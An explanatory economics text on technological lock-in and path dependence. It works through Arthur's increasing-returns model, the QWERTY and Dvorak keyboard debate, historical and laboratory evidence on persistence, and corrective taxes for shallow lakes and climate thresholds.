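A government that stopped the subsidy after 120 sales would have spent $2,040, and every later buyer would choose A. To be sure that B wins, it must continue until B leads by 20, the barrier that applies without the subsidy. Sales figures during the subsidy are a poor guide to when it can end, because every buyer chooses B from the first day. The $1 subsidy in the earlier race must also continue until B leads by 20. A lead of 10 keeps everyone buying B while the payments last, but if they stopped there, A would still have one chance in four of winning.

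Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) simulated Arthur's model with 20,000 adopters in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*. Forcing the leading technology out usually locked in its rival, and the two technologies returned to sharing the market only if the market was large enough. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff also say that lock-in usually survives when the strength of the network effects changes by orders of magnitude.

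That last claim refers to reducing r, which they call the network effect of the winning technology, and raising s, which they assign to the losing one. In the payoffs they print, however, r measures how much one type of adopter gains from earlier sales of either technology, and s does the same for the other type. In the port, a lower r would leave householders with A, which they like anyway, and a higher s would tie sailors to A more firmly, so neither change could free the market. Lowering s might. If sailors gained only 1 cent from each earlier sale, a lead of 140 would be worth $1.40 to them, less than their $2 preference for B, and they would return to B without any subsidy. With a lead of several thousand, they would still choose A.

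### Finding and measuring increasing returns

Arthur left it to later research to show whether any part of the real economy behaves like his model. Anyone applying the model to a particular case has to find out why the leading product improves with use, and by how much.

One source of increasing returns is learning. Supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once their designers had experience from actual flights. Learning is usually measured by how much unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the thousandth unit costs $100 and the two-thousandth costs $80, the fall is 20 per cent. But materials may also have become cheaper, and low prices cause high sales as well as result from them. Comparing factories that gained experience at different speeds during the same years helps isolate the effect of learning. A's sales give it no learning advantage over B if B's makers can copy everything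 A's makers discover. Savings from sheer volume work in a similar way, and Arthur cites strong econometric evidence of them on American railroads as freight traffic became denser.

Products can also become more valuable because other people use them, which economists call a network effect. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a gauge if more of its connecting lines use it. A researcher could measure this by comparing the change in a line's traffic after a neighbouring line converts to its gauge with the change on lines whose neighbours did not convert. For ordinary goods, the researcher could measure how much more people pay for a product that works with the leading standard than for an otherwise identical one that doesn't. People may also buy a popular product because they take its popularity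 as a sign of quality, which can look like a network effect in sales figures.

The remaining source is what people invest around a product. Typists train on one keyboard, shops stock the parts for one machine, and factories arrange their other equipment to fit it. Arthur thought that in the most common real case, people choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, everything around it has adapted to it. His best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. A researcher can measure the cost of switching by adding up what a user would spend on new equipment and retraining, plus the output lost while learning. The researcher can also look at what newcomers choose, since they have nothing to write off. If they freely choose the rival product, the existing users face a one-time cost of switching, and the market will change as newcomers replace them. If newcomers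 choose the old product too, something about its popularity is probably attracting them.

### When the gains run out

The port example assumes that the lamps improve by 10 cents with every sale, without limit, which would not happen with real lamps. Arthur notes that if returns level off, two technologies may be able to share the market.

Suppose each lamp stops improving after 50 sales, when experience has added $5 to its value. If both lamps pass 30 sales before either gets 20 ahead, neither can ever gain the advantage of more than $2 it needs to win over the other's buyers, so householders will keep buying A and sailors will keep buying B. But A can still lock B out if it gets far enough ahead early on.

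Levelling off also limits the subsidy needed to end A's lock-in. Even if A has sold a million lamps and B none, A's experience is worth only $5. However large A's lead, a subsidy for B of just over $3 persuades the sailors to switch, and one of just over $7 persuades everybody. The smaller subsidy can end once B has sold 31 lamps, because sailors then prefer B without it. Householders keep buying A throughout, so B's success does not lock A out, unlike most of the forced changes in Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's simulations. An estimate of how fast a product improves is therefore of limited use without an estimate of when it will stop improving.

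### When someone owns the technology

In Arthur's model, no one owns the technologies, so no one has a reason to lose money getting one started. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) studies technologies with sponsors, owners who can sell at a loss at first and profit after their product has become the standard.

Suppose the inventor of lamp B holds a patent on it, while many firms make A and sell it at cost. With A ahead by 140, the inventor has to offer a discount of just over $16, but can reduce it by 10 cents with each sale as the gap closes. After 160 sales and about $1,290 in discounts, B is 20 ahead. The inventor can then raise the price by 10 cents with each further sale without losing even the householders, and recovers the $1,290 from roughly the next 160 buyers. An inventor with enough money and patience might therefore end the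 lock-in without government help. If A also had an owner, that owner could cut A's price in response, and the outcome would depend on which owner stood to gain more from winning.

The technology that is most profitable for its owner is not always the best one for buyers. Katz and Shapiro find that a technology with a sponsor, or owner, can beat one without a sponsor even when it is inferior. When neither has a sponsor, the technology that is better today has the advantage, even if the other would be better later, but when both have sponsors, the advantage goes to the one that will be better later. An official looking at a lagging technology should therefore ask whether anybody owns it, because without an owner it may be lagging only because no one had a reason to pay for its early losses.

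### When buyers look ahead

The port's buyers consider only past sales, but people choosing a standard also care who will use it in future. In his 1989 article, Arthur warns that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse.

Suppose a buyer also gains 10 cents from each of the next 100 buyers who choose the same lamp, because shops will then keep stocking parts for it. Sales are level, but everyone expects A to win. A sailor who buys A expects to gain $10 from later buyers, more than the $2 lost by giving up B. Sailors therefore buy A from the first sale, and the expectation comes true, so the market locks in before either lamp has a lead. If everyone had expected B to win, B would have won in the same way.

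Expectations can also overturn a lead. If A is 60 ahead, a householder values it at $8 more than B, counting past sales and personal taste. But if they expect the next 100 people to buy B, B gains $10 in value and becomes the better choice. This can happen whenever A's lead is below 80. It resembles the middle range in Krugman's model of two industries, where beliefs determine which way workers move.

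When A leads by 140, householders won't buy B just because they expect everyone else to, but that expectation lowers the subsidy needed to persuade them from just above $16 to just above $6. It also lets the government stop paying sooner. After 61 sales of B, A's lead is down to 79, and buyers who still expect others to choose B will choose it without a subsidy. But if they take the end of the payments as a sign that B has failed, they will go back to A.

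## Telling lock-in from ordinary persistence in the historical record

A product can lead its market for a century without locking anyone in. It may be the best one available, its users may be waiting for working equipment to wear out before they switch, or a better product may cost more to adopt than the improvement is worth. To show that lock-in did harm worth repairing, a historian has to establish that people had a better alternative, that switching would have been worth its full cost, and that they kept the old choice because others kept it. In the example of the port with two lamps, these facts followed from the given numbers. Historians have to estimate them, and they have disagreed about the QWERTY keyboard for forty years.

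### How QWERTY won

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error because its typebars jammed when someone typed fast. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s the United States had hardly more than 5,000 of them, and rivals were finding ways to build typewriters that didn't jam. Some of these machines had a layout called Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

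Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY too. David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers had adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices already had. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys more easily than typists could relearn them, so the manufacturers switched. David concludes that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

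Sholes and Remington had a good reason to choose the QWERTY layout. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout came about as close to solving the jamming problem as its designers could have managed in 1873. But that problem soon disappeared, so it does not justify keeping QWERTY now.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed David's account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and repeated their case for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They found many typing contests in old newspapers, contradicting popular histories that said QWERTY triumphed because Frank McGurrin, a Remington typist, won an 1888 contest in Cincinnati as the world's only touch typist. In New York in August 1888, McGurrin typed 95.8 words a minute and the runner-up typed 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute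 for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, since most offices buying typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet.

The economic historian Puffert, who wrote the EH.net article on path dependence, points out that this does not refute David's main argument, which relied on typing schools rather than on one contest. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that manufacturers could have offered training, but not that they did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. How QWERTY won is therefore still uncertain.

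### Was Dvorak's keyboard better?

August Dvorak patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard layout in the 1930s. David repeated a claim that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that, if the claim were true, an employer would recover the cost at least 23 times in the first year, and asked why firms with large typing pools would ignore such a return.

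They eventually traced a copy of the Navy report to a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation in a Vermont farmhouse. Fourteen typists had retrained on Dvorak, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 per cent. Eighteen others had practised on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the Dvorak group had started far below the Navy's standard despite good dexterity scores, so they might have improved on any keyboard. The report gave no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. The experimenters also measured the Dvorak typists' gain from their first and last tests, but the QWERTY typists' gain from the averages of their first four and last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and, according to Earle Strong, who later ran his own test, was in charge of the Navy experiment.

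Strong ran his test for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds on Dvorak. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government to keep QWERTY and train people on it.

Strong's test had a better comparison group than the Navy's, but it had only ten people on each side, and he may not have been neutral either. A forum thread, *Dvorak keyboard*, quotes a 1949 letter in which Strong opposed buying the new keyboards and said he had developed material on speeding up typists on the old one. If the letter is genuine, it is a reason to repeat the test, but it doesn't show that the test was flawed. Later studies without a comparison group also found slow retraining. Six typists at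 Western Electric were 2.6 per cent faster after 104 hours on Dvorak, and typists at Oregon State University were still slightly slower after 100 hours than they had been before retraining.

Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and a typist then types for 1,000 hours a year. An advantage of 2 per cent would save those 100 hours in about five years, and one of 10 per cent in just over one. Strong's comparison group matters because the same 100 hours of practice on QWERTY might also have made the typist faster. If that gain were 5 per cent, a Dvorak advantage of 5 per cent would save no time by comparison.

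The evidence for a better alternative to QWERTY is modest, and the evidence that existing typists should have switched is poor. Puffert accepts the second point but still thinks history left us with a somewhat less efficient keyboard. This is much weaker than the claim that retraining typists would recover its cost within ten days.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The dispute was partly about what "lock-in" is supposed to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguished three degrees of path dependence and illustrated them with the home video formats VHS and Beta.

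| Degree | What happened | If it were true of VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasted, and no better option was available | The formats were equally good and one had to win |
| Second | The choice proved worse, but people could not have known, or cannot now do better at an acceptable cost | Beta proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | People could have known of a better and feasible option, but did not get it | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each thought the others wanted VHS |

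In their view, only the third degree is a market failure, because it is the only one in which people could have done better with what they knew at the time. They doubt that it happens often, since whoever sees a better arrangement can usually profit by bringing it about. They also deny that VHS was inferior. Early Beta cassettes, unlike VHS cassettes, could not hold a full American football game.

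The railway gauge that most of the world uses fits the second degree. The engineer George Stephenson brought it from a coal tramway near Newcastle, and Puffert writes that many engineers today would choose a wider one if they were starting again, but they do not think the gain is worth the cost of converting. Spain, whose gauge differs from its neighbours', would have had to spend an estimated $5 billion to convert. These railways are locked in, and governments should probably leave most of them alone.

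David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the critics' reasoning was circular. They took the fact that nobody had switched as evidence that switching was not worthwhile, which assumes that markets correct their own failures. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not adopted a better keyboard. David distinguished what is profitable for one company, given what everyone else uses, from what would be best for everyone together. He is right about that, but McCloskey's question still has some force, because a company that size buys its own machines and can train its own staff. If Dvorak were much faster, the company could keep a good part of the gain, even if it had to retrain each newcomer.

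David also objected to having to prove that the loss was large. Economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picked the best option when network effects or learning are present, so he thought those who believe it did should provide the evidence. And he thought that looking only at today's keyboards missed the losses people had already suffered on older machines and in working around the standard's defects. This seems fair as a rule for historians. But a government deciding whether to pay for a switch needs an estimate of the gain, whoever bears the burden of proof in the academic debate, and it cannot recover what earlier typists lost.

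David wrote that to show path dependence, a historian needs to find a moment when several lasting outcomes were possible, and to show that whatever decided between them had little to do with the consequences that matter to us now. Showing that the outcome was inefficient takes a further argument, and David did not think inefficiency was the main point. Much of the quarrel arose because one side was attacking the claim of inefficiency while the other was defending the claim of path dependence.

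### Britain's small coal wagons

Puffert's best candidate for the third degree is the small, badly braked wagon in which British railways hauled coal until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries owned many of these wagons, and older regulations obliged the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a cheap way of making small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries.

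The railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, so no owner gained much by going first. A corrective subsidy for the first large wagon would therefore have been small, as in the two-household economy. After the war the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the old wagons were soon replaced.

Whether this counts as third-degree depends on what we include in the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a change like any other cost, so they see nothing wrong if it exceeds the gain. But organising was expensive here largely because the law had divided up ownership, and Parliament could change the law. The problem might therefore be well worth fixing for a government even if no railway company could fix it profitably. Scott did not estimate the cost of the legal change, so the case for calling this third-degree is strong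 but incomplete.

### Keyboards in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and so knows which option is better. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used this to look for lock-in directly. Four people, two of each type (like buyers and sellers), repeatedly chose between two trading platforms. Everyone wanted to be with the other type and away from their own. They all had to use one platform for five rounds, which gave it a head start, and could choose for the next ten.

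Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their result that players never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty such contests. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, announced that the market always goes to the superior platform. The economist and blogger Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment did not really contain increasing returns in David's sense, so it was no surprise that the players escaped the inferior platform.

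The inferior platform was nevertheless a real equilibrium. In one version, each player earned 9 points a round after fees if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one, while a player who switched to the better platform alone earned 1. But the groups were small and a player whose switch failed lost only 6 points, so a few players willing to experiment could move the whole market, as a few stray drivers could on the island when it had only ten drivers.

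Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment in Oslo and got the same result. They then raised one payoff from 13 points before fees to 24. It went to a player who was the only one of their type on the worse platform when both players of the other type were there too. That arrangement could not last, because the other player of the same type would want to come back, and the change left the stable outcomes and everyone's best replies as they were. The better platform had kept over 80 per cent of players with the original payoffs, once they had settled down, but it had less than 30 per cent in the final ten rounds with the new one. Heggedal and Helland think that players repeated choices that had recently earned them high payoffs, so occasionally receiving 24 points kept drawing them back to the worse platform. They also found that a head start for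 the worse platform reduced later coordination on the better one.

*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when one was clearly better. According to Heggedal and Helland, though, the more efficient platform's share in that experiment hovered at only 50 to 60 per cent when the worse platform was the less risky choice. People in the laboratory can therefore get stuck on a worse platform, but whether they do can depend on details that standard theory treats as irrelevant and that a historian could hardly recover from a typewriter company's records.

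### Bombed cities, a lost airport and forgotten rapids

Historians cannot set payoffs, but they can look for large shocks that moved an activity and later ended. If the activity then returns to its old location, something about that location probably attracts it. If it stays in the new one, there may have been more than one place where it could settle.

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein tested whether the American bombing of Japan permanently changed the relative sizes of its cities. The bombing hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960, using deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of the early change that bombing had caused. Later growth would have been unrelated to that part if the damage had been permanent, whereas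 full recovery would have meant an extra point of growth after 1947 for each percentage point lost to bombing. The estimate was very close to full recovery, and most cities regained their earlier rank within about 15 years. In a 2008 follow-up, they examined eight manufacturing industries across 114 cities and found that a city typically also recovered the industries it had before.

Berlin had Germany's leading airport before the war. Division left West Berlin an enclave inside East Germany, and Frankfurt became the hub. *History and Industry Location* (2011), by Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf, follows passenger numbers at Germany's main airports from the 1920s to 2002 and finds no sign of the hub moving back after reunification in 1990. The paper also estimates how much traffic each city would attract because of its location. The difference between Berlin and Frankfurt was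 small compared with the cost of building a new hub, so it does not easily explain why Frankfurt kept its position.

In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied places in the eastern United States where rapids had once forced boatmen to unload and carry their goods around the falls. Towns such as Richmond and Augusta grew up there. Canals and railways long ago made the stop permanently unnecessary, yet these places are still much more densely populated than others along the same rivers. Bleakley and Lin considered whether old buildings and railways were keeping people there. If so, the towns should have had more of these than equally dense places elsewhere, and declined as the buildings and railways wore out. They found little sign of this, which suggests that people stay largely because other people are there.

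| Study | How long the disruption lasted | What people could build elsewhere meanwhile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | A few years | Very little | Returned |
| German air hub | About 40 years | A complete rival hub | Stayed in the new place |
| American portage towns | Permanent loss of the original advantage | Any number of rival towns | Stayed in the old place |

These results are compatible. A shock moves an activity to a new equilibrium only if it pushes the activity out of the old basin of attraction. Bombing emptied Japanese cities, but the survivors still owned land there, the streets and harbours remained, and everyone could guess where the others would return. No rival city had been built in the meantime. Japan is also mountainous, so good sites for large cities are scarce. In Germany, by contrast, airlines spent four decades building their networks around Frankfurt.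 An air hub is also easier to move than a city, because most of its passengers live somewhere else.

The Japanese study doesn't prove that cities have only one equilibrium, since the shock may have been too small or too short. The German study is good evidence of two equilibria, but it covers only one hub in one country. The portage study has no temporary shock to the towns, so a lasting advantage that Bleakley and Lin did not measure could explain part of the difference.

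None of the three studies shows that people ended up in the wrong place. Frankfurt may be as good a hub as Berlin, and the small difference behind Redding, Sturm and Wolf's argument for lock-in also implies that moving the hub back would gain little. *Resetting the Urban Network*, a 2018 study of Roman towns by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch, comes closest to showing a loss. Town life largely collapsed in Britain after the Romans left, but survived better in France. When towns revived, British ones appeared at new sites with better access to the sea, while French ones more often stayed at Roman sites, and coastal access later helped towns grow. The study still doesn't show whether moving a French town would have been worth the expense.

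### Power stations and car engines

Writers on energy often use "lock-in" for equipment that lasts a long time. Dan Tong and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and other fossil-fuel equipment would emit about 658 billion tons of carbon dioxide if they ran for their usual lifetimes. That is a serious problem for the climate, but it could end as the equipment wore out, so to identify lock-in we need to know what people build to replace it.

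Kyle Meng studied lock-in in American electricity in *Estimating Path Dependence in Energy Transitions*, first circulated in 2016. Local coal supplies changed over the twentieth century partly because of how deep the coal lay, which was unrelated to plans for power stations. Meng found that a temporary change in supply affected the mix of fuels in the next two generations of power plants, and that the effect grew stronger. His tests suggested that economies of scale were the cause.

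Car makers also tend to keep developing the technologies they already know. Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined patents from 80 countries in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, published in 2016. Firms with many past patents on petrol and diesel engines went on to produce more of them, and firms with experience in electric, hybrid or hydrogen cars produced more of those. But firms also responded to prices, producing roughly 10 per cent more clean patents where fuel, including tax, was 10 per cent more expensive. History influenced these firms, but they were still flexible in Arthur's sense, so path dependence by itself doesn't mean that a tax will fail.

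In a 2023 paper, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues used a model of the same process to examine the American shale gas boom. Cheap gas replaced coal and reduced emissions at first, but it also made research on clean energy less profitable. In their simulations, the economy falls into a "fossil-fuel trap" in which research keeps moving away from renewables. The trap is a prediction from a fitted model, not an observation, and it depends on how strongly new inventions build on old ones.

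Nuclear power shows how hard it is to identify a better alternative in hindsight. Puffert summarises Robin Cowan's argument that the light-water reactor, which engineers had developed for submarines, became the standard because Cold War governments wanted to show peaceful uses of the atom quickly. Each new reactor then added to engineers' experience with that design. Cowan gives scientific reasons to think other designs could have become superior with as much development, but they never received it, so nobody knows what they would have cost.

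### What to look for

The most useful evidence comes from people who don't depend on others' choices. If someone working alone, with nothing to relearn or replace, still picks the old product, it may be better. If people would pick the new product when working alone but keep the old one when working with others, others' choices are probably holding them back. Cowan and Philip Gunby found a case in farming, which Puffert also describes. Some farmers could control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields killed the insects, so a farmer's best method depended on what the neighbours used.

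An analyst can also look for an event that removed the need to coordinate. Nationalisation did this for the coal wagons, and a better design quickly replaced them. Computers did something similar for keyboards. The Apple IIc had a switch that changed QWERTY to Dvorak, and today anyone can change the layout in software for free. Few people have done so, as the Reason article noted in 1996. Habit, shared computers and school lessons could explain some of this, but if Dvorak were as good as once claimed, many more people who type all day on their own machines should have switched.

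| What to check | Sign of ordinary persistence | Sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose when they need not match anyone | The old option | The new option |
| What people do when equipment wears out | They switch | They replace like with like, to fit what others use |
| What happens after a long disruption ends | The old pattern returns | The new pattern stays |
| What happens when one owner can decide for everyone | Nothing changes | The new option spreads quickly |

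No single sign is decisive. People may replace like with like because it is still the best product, and an old pattern may return because the disruption was too short. The signs in the last column also don't measure how much people are losing. To measure that, one must separately estimate what the alternative would yield and subtract the full cost of moving everyone to it. Scott's estimate for the wagons was far above zero, though nobody had yet priced the legal change. The loss is probably close to zero for QWERTY typists, and nobody has shown that it is positive for the German air hub.

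## Checking the harm for thresholds that do not reverse

British railways got rid of their small coal wagons soon after one owner could decide for everyone. A single owner would find it harder to clear a murky lake, because the water itself keeps the lake murky. The further pollution has to fall before the water clears, the harder the job is, and in some lakes even stopping pollution completely is not enough.

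### How a lake turns murky

*The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) describes how phosphorus from fertiliser and sewage feeds algae in a shallow lake, and the algae cloud the water. Plants on the bottom die for lack of light, and many species disappear with them, including water fleas that graze on the algae. The algae then grow more easily, even if no more phosphorus comes in.

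Ecologists describe this with one equation. If x is the stock of phosphorus in the algae, then at any moment it changes at the rate

a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here a is the inflow from farms and towns, and bx is what the lake loses as phosphorus settles or flows out. The last term is the phosphorus the lake feeds back to the algae. This feedback is 0.01 at a stock of 0.1, but 0.5 at a stock of 1. If b is 0.52, that is enough to replace nearly everything the lake loses at a stock of 1.

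The lake settles where the three terms add up to zero. With b at 0.52, this can happen at two different stocks for the same inflow.

| Inflow | Stock if the lake starts clear | Stock if the lake starts murky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 (it turns murky) | 1.47 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.04 (it clears) |

The inflow that holds the stock steady at x is bx − x²/(1 + x²). As x grows from zero, this inflow rises to 0.0735 at a stock of 0.31, falls to 0.0196 at a stock of 0.96, and then rises again. These two turning points are the thresholds, and the gap between them is called hysteresis. No clear state can persist at an inflow above 0.0735, so the stock climbs to about 1.4. After that, only an inflow below 0.0196 will clear the lake, a cut of 73 per cent from the level at which it turned murky.

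The size of the gap depends on b. If b is above about 0.65, the lake has no jump at all.

| Loss rate b | Turns murky above an inflow of | Clears below an inflow of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | Never |
| 0.48 | 0.062 | Never |

If b is 0.5 or less, the lake stays murky even if the inflow stops completely. With b at 0.48 and no inflow, the stock settles at 1.33. Mäler and colleagues suggest changing b itself, for example by releasing a certain type of fish. According to the equation, removing phosphorus directly until the stock is below 0.75 would also work, because with no inflow the lake would then clear by itself.

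Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the equation's parameters differ considerably from lake to lake. This matters for policy because cutting runoff can restore a lake with a loss rate of 0.52, though at high cost, but not one with a loss rate of 0.50.

### The same tax before and after

Suppose an inflow of 0.001 represents one ton of phosphorus a year, and b is 0.52. Farms around the lake release 100 tons a year without a tax, and each dollar of tax per kilogram cuts their annual release by one ton. A tax of $30 per kilogram reduces the inflow to 70 tons a year and keeps a clear lake clear. The farmers give up about $450,000 a year in output.

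If the government waits until the lake is murky, the same $30 tax still cuts the inflow to 70 tons, but the stock only falls to 1.42. Clearing the lake then requires an $81 tax, which cuts the inflow to 19 tons and costs the farmers about $3.3 million a year in output, seven times as much as the $30 tax. The lake still recovers very slowly, because 19 tons is only just below the threshold. Officials who saw little change after several years might wrongly conclude that the tax was useless.

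The $81 tax doesn't have to be permanent, though. With an inflow of 70 tons, any stock below 0.40 leads back to the clear state, so the government can lower the tax to $30 once the stock is below that level. If it lowers the tax at a stock of 0.45, the lake turns murky again. This is the same problem as ending the subsidy for lamp B before B was far enough ahead.

A lake can also recover from a period of excessive inflow. Suppose the farms have been releasing 80 tons a year and the government notices when the stock has reached 0.50. If it cuts the inflow to 70 tons, the stock will keep rising. If it cuts the inflow to 50 tons, the stock will fall, because it is still below the edge of the clear basin, which is at 0.58 for that inflow. The lake can therefore recover even though the inflow has already crossed its own threshold. The stock keeps rising while the government waits, so a later cut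 has to be deeper.

A lake shows some warning signs before it turns murky, unlike the poisoned reservoir in the soot example. If the harm grows with the square of the stock, one more ton a year eventually does about twice as much harm at 60 tons as at 50, five times as much at 70 and 17 times as much at 73. A tax based on this harm would rise steeply near the threshold. But the inspector has to measure the harm after the lake has settled, which takes longest when it is close to turning murky. Someone who measured a year after each change would find much less harm and set the tax too low.

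### Whether a tax can bring the lake back

Mäler and colleagues asked this about communities that share a lake. Each community gains from releasing phosphorus, because its farms can grow, but loses as phosphorus builds up in the lake. In their main example, b is 0.6, so the lake turns murky when total inflow rises to 0.102 and clears only when it falls to about 0.090. The best arrangement is a total inflow of about 0.1 with a phosphorus stock of 0.33, which is uncomfortably close to the threshold where the lake turns murky.

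If two communities each ignore the harm to the other, the lake can settle in either of two equilibria. In the first, the lake is clear, with a stock of 0.36, and both communities are almost as well off as they could be. In the second, it is murky, with a stock of 1.51 and double the inflow. By the model's measure of welfare, the murky equilibrium is as bad as keeping the lake clear but having to cut each community's runoff by about three quarters.

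A tax can get them out, but at every moment it must equal the harm that a release will do to the other community over the lake's whole future, as the lake follows its best path. Mäler and colleagues show that when people discount the future slowly enough, this path leads to the clear state from any starting point, even though the inflow has to fall well below its final level on the way. So hysteresis alone doesn't stop a corrective tax from working. The island of drivers was different, since no correct price for one driver at a time could make the change worthwhile.

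With faster discounting, the best path depends on how murky the lake is at the start. If it is murky enough, the cost of clearing it comes too early and the benefit too late, so the correct tax leaves it as it is. The same can happen if the communities care less about clean water, and a murky lake is the better choice when they give it about a third of the weight it has in the main example. So a lake that stays murky doesn't prove that the tax was set wrongly.

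Someone would have to keep adjusting the ideal tax. Mäler and colleagues also tried a constant tax, set at the rate that would be right once the lake had reached its best, clear state. With two communities, this tax works from either equilibrium. With ten, the lake still has only one stable state, the clear one. With a hundred, a murky state reappears and the lake may stay in it.

The number of communities matters because each one responds to the harm it suffers as well as to the tax. With two communities, each suffers enough from the murky water to cut its runoff further than the tax alone would make it, which takes the inflow below 0.090. With a hundred, each suffers almost none of the harm it causes, so their runoff depends almost entirely on the tax. They release about 0.1 in total whether the lake is clear or murky, which is the right amount for a clear lake but too much to clear a murky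 one.

In this example, a rate about 13 per cent higher would be enough to clear the lake, and the government could lower it afterwards. With b at 0.52, the increase would have to be much larger, as it was for the farms. Two rates may therefore achieve most of what a continuously changing tax would, provided the government knows when to switch.

*On the optimal taxation of common-pool resources* (Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for a tax that depends on the current state of the lake and steers it onto the best path. The government could publish the tax schedule in advance and then only measure the water. *Controlling Stock Externalities* compares a continuously varying tax with one that the government can set only once or twice. It finds that delaying a one-time tax is desirable if the environment is still in better condition than its best long-run state, or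 if adjusting to the tax is costly enough. Delay would be risky for a lake near a threshold, because at b = 0.6 the inflow at the best long-run state is only 2 per cent below the inflow that turns the water murky.

Communities may also react to each other as the lake changes. If each expects the others to cut back when the water gets worse, its own pollution harms it less, because the others will partly offset it. Mäler and colleagues expect more phosphorus in the lake in this case, though they could not solve this version of the model.

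The single-equation model may be too simple for some lakes. Grass, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2017) used a fuller model in which some parts of the lake change quickly and others slowly. When users act separately and starting stocks are high, only the bad equilibrium exists, so they cannot reach the good one by changing their expectations. Applying the simple model's best policy to the fuller model usually gave only slightly worse results, but in some cases it sent the lake into the wrong basin.

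### Charging for a threshold before anyone reaches it

Climate economists make a good case that corrective taxes can still be useful when the harm has thresholds. Nobody knows exactly where most thresholds are, so each further unit of pollution adds a little to the chance of crossing one. A government can account for that added chance when it sets the tax.

Suppose the soot factory will permanently poison the reservoir, at a cost of $10,000, if its emissions reach a threshold that is equally likely to be any whole number of tons a year from 1 to 100. Each ton then adds one percentage point to the risk, or $100 in expected harm. The first ton also does $1 of ordinary damage, so the right tax on it is $101, and at that rate the factory catches all its soot. Because the threshold is uncertain, expected harm rises smoothly with emissions, and an ordinary corrective tax can deal with it.

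Now suppose the factory has already released 50 tons a year without poisoning anything. The first 50 tons are evidently safe, so the threshold must be one of the other 50 numbers. The fifty-first ton therefore has a one in 50 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, which adds $200 to the tax on it. This charge should apply only to releases above the level already tried, so the tax on the first 50 tons should cover only ordinary damage, and the factory should release 40 tons as before.

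Climate models include the same kind of learning. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who faces possible abrupt and irreversible changes in the climate and learns about the threshold by observing what happens each period. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers peak warming under the optimal policy by up to 0.5°C. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), the possibility of tipping raised the near-term tax by up to 45 per cent in the base case.

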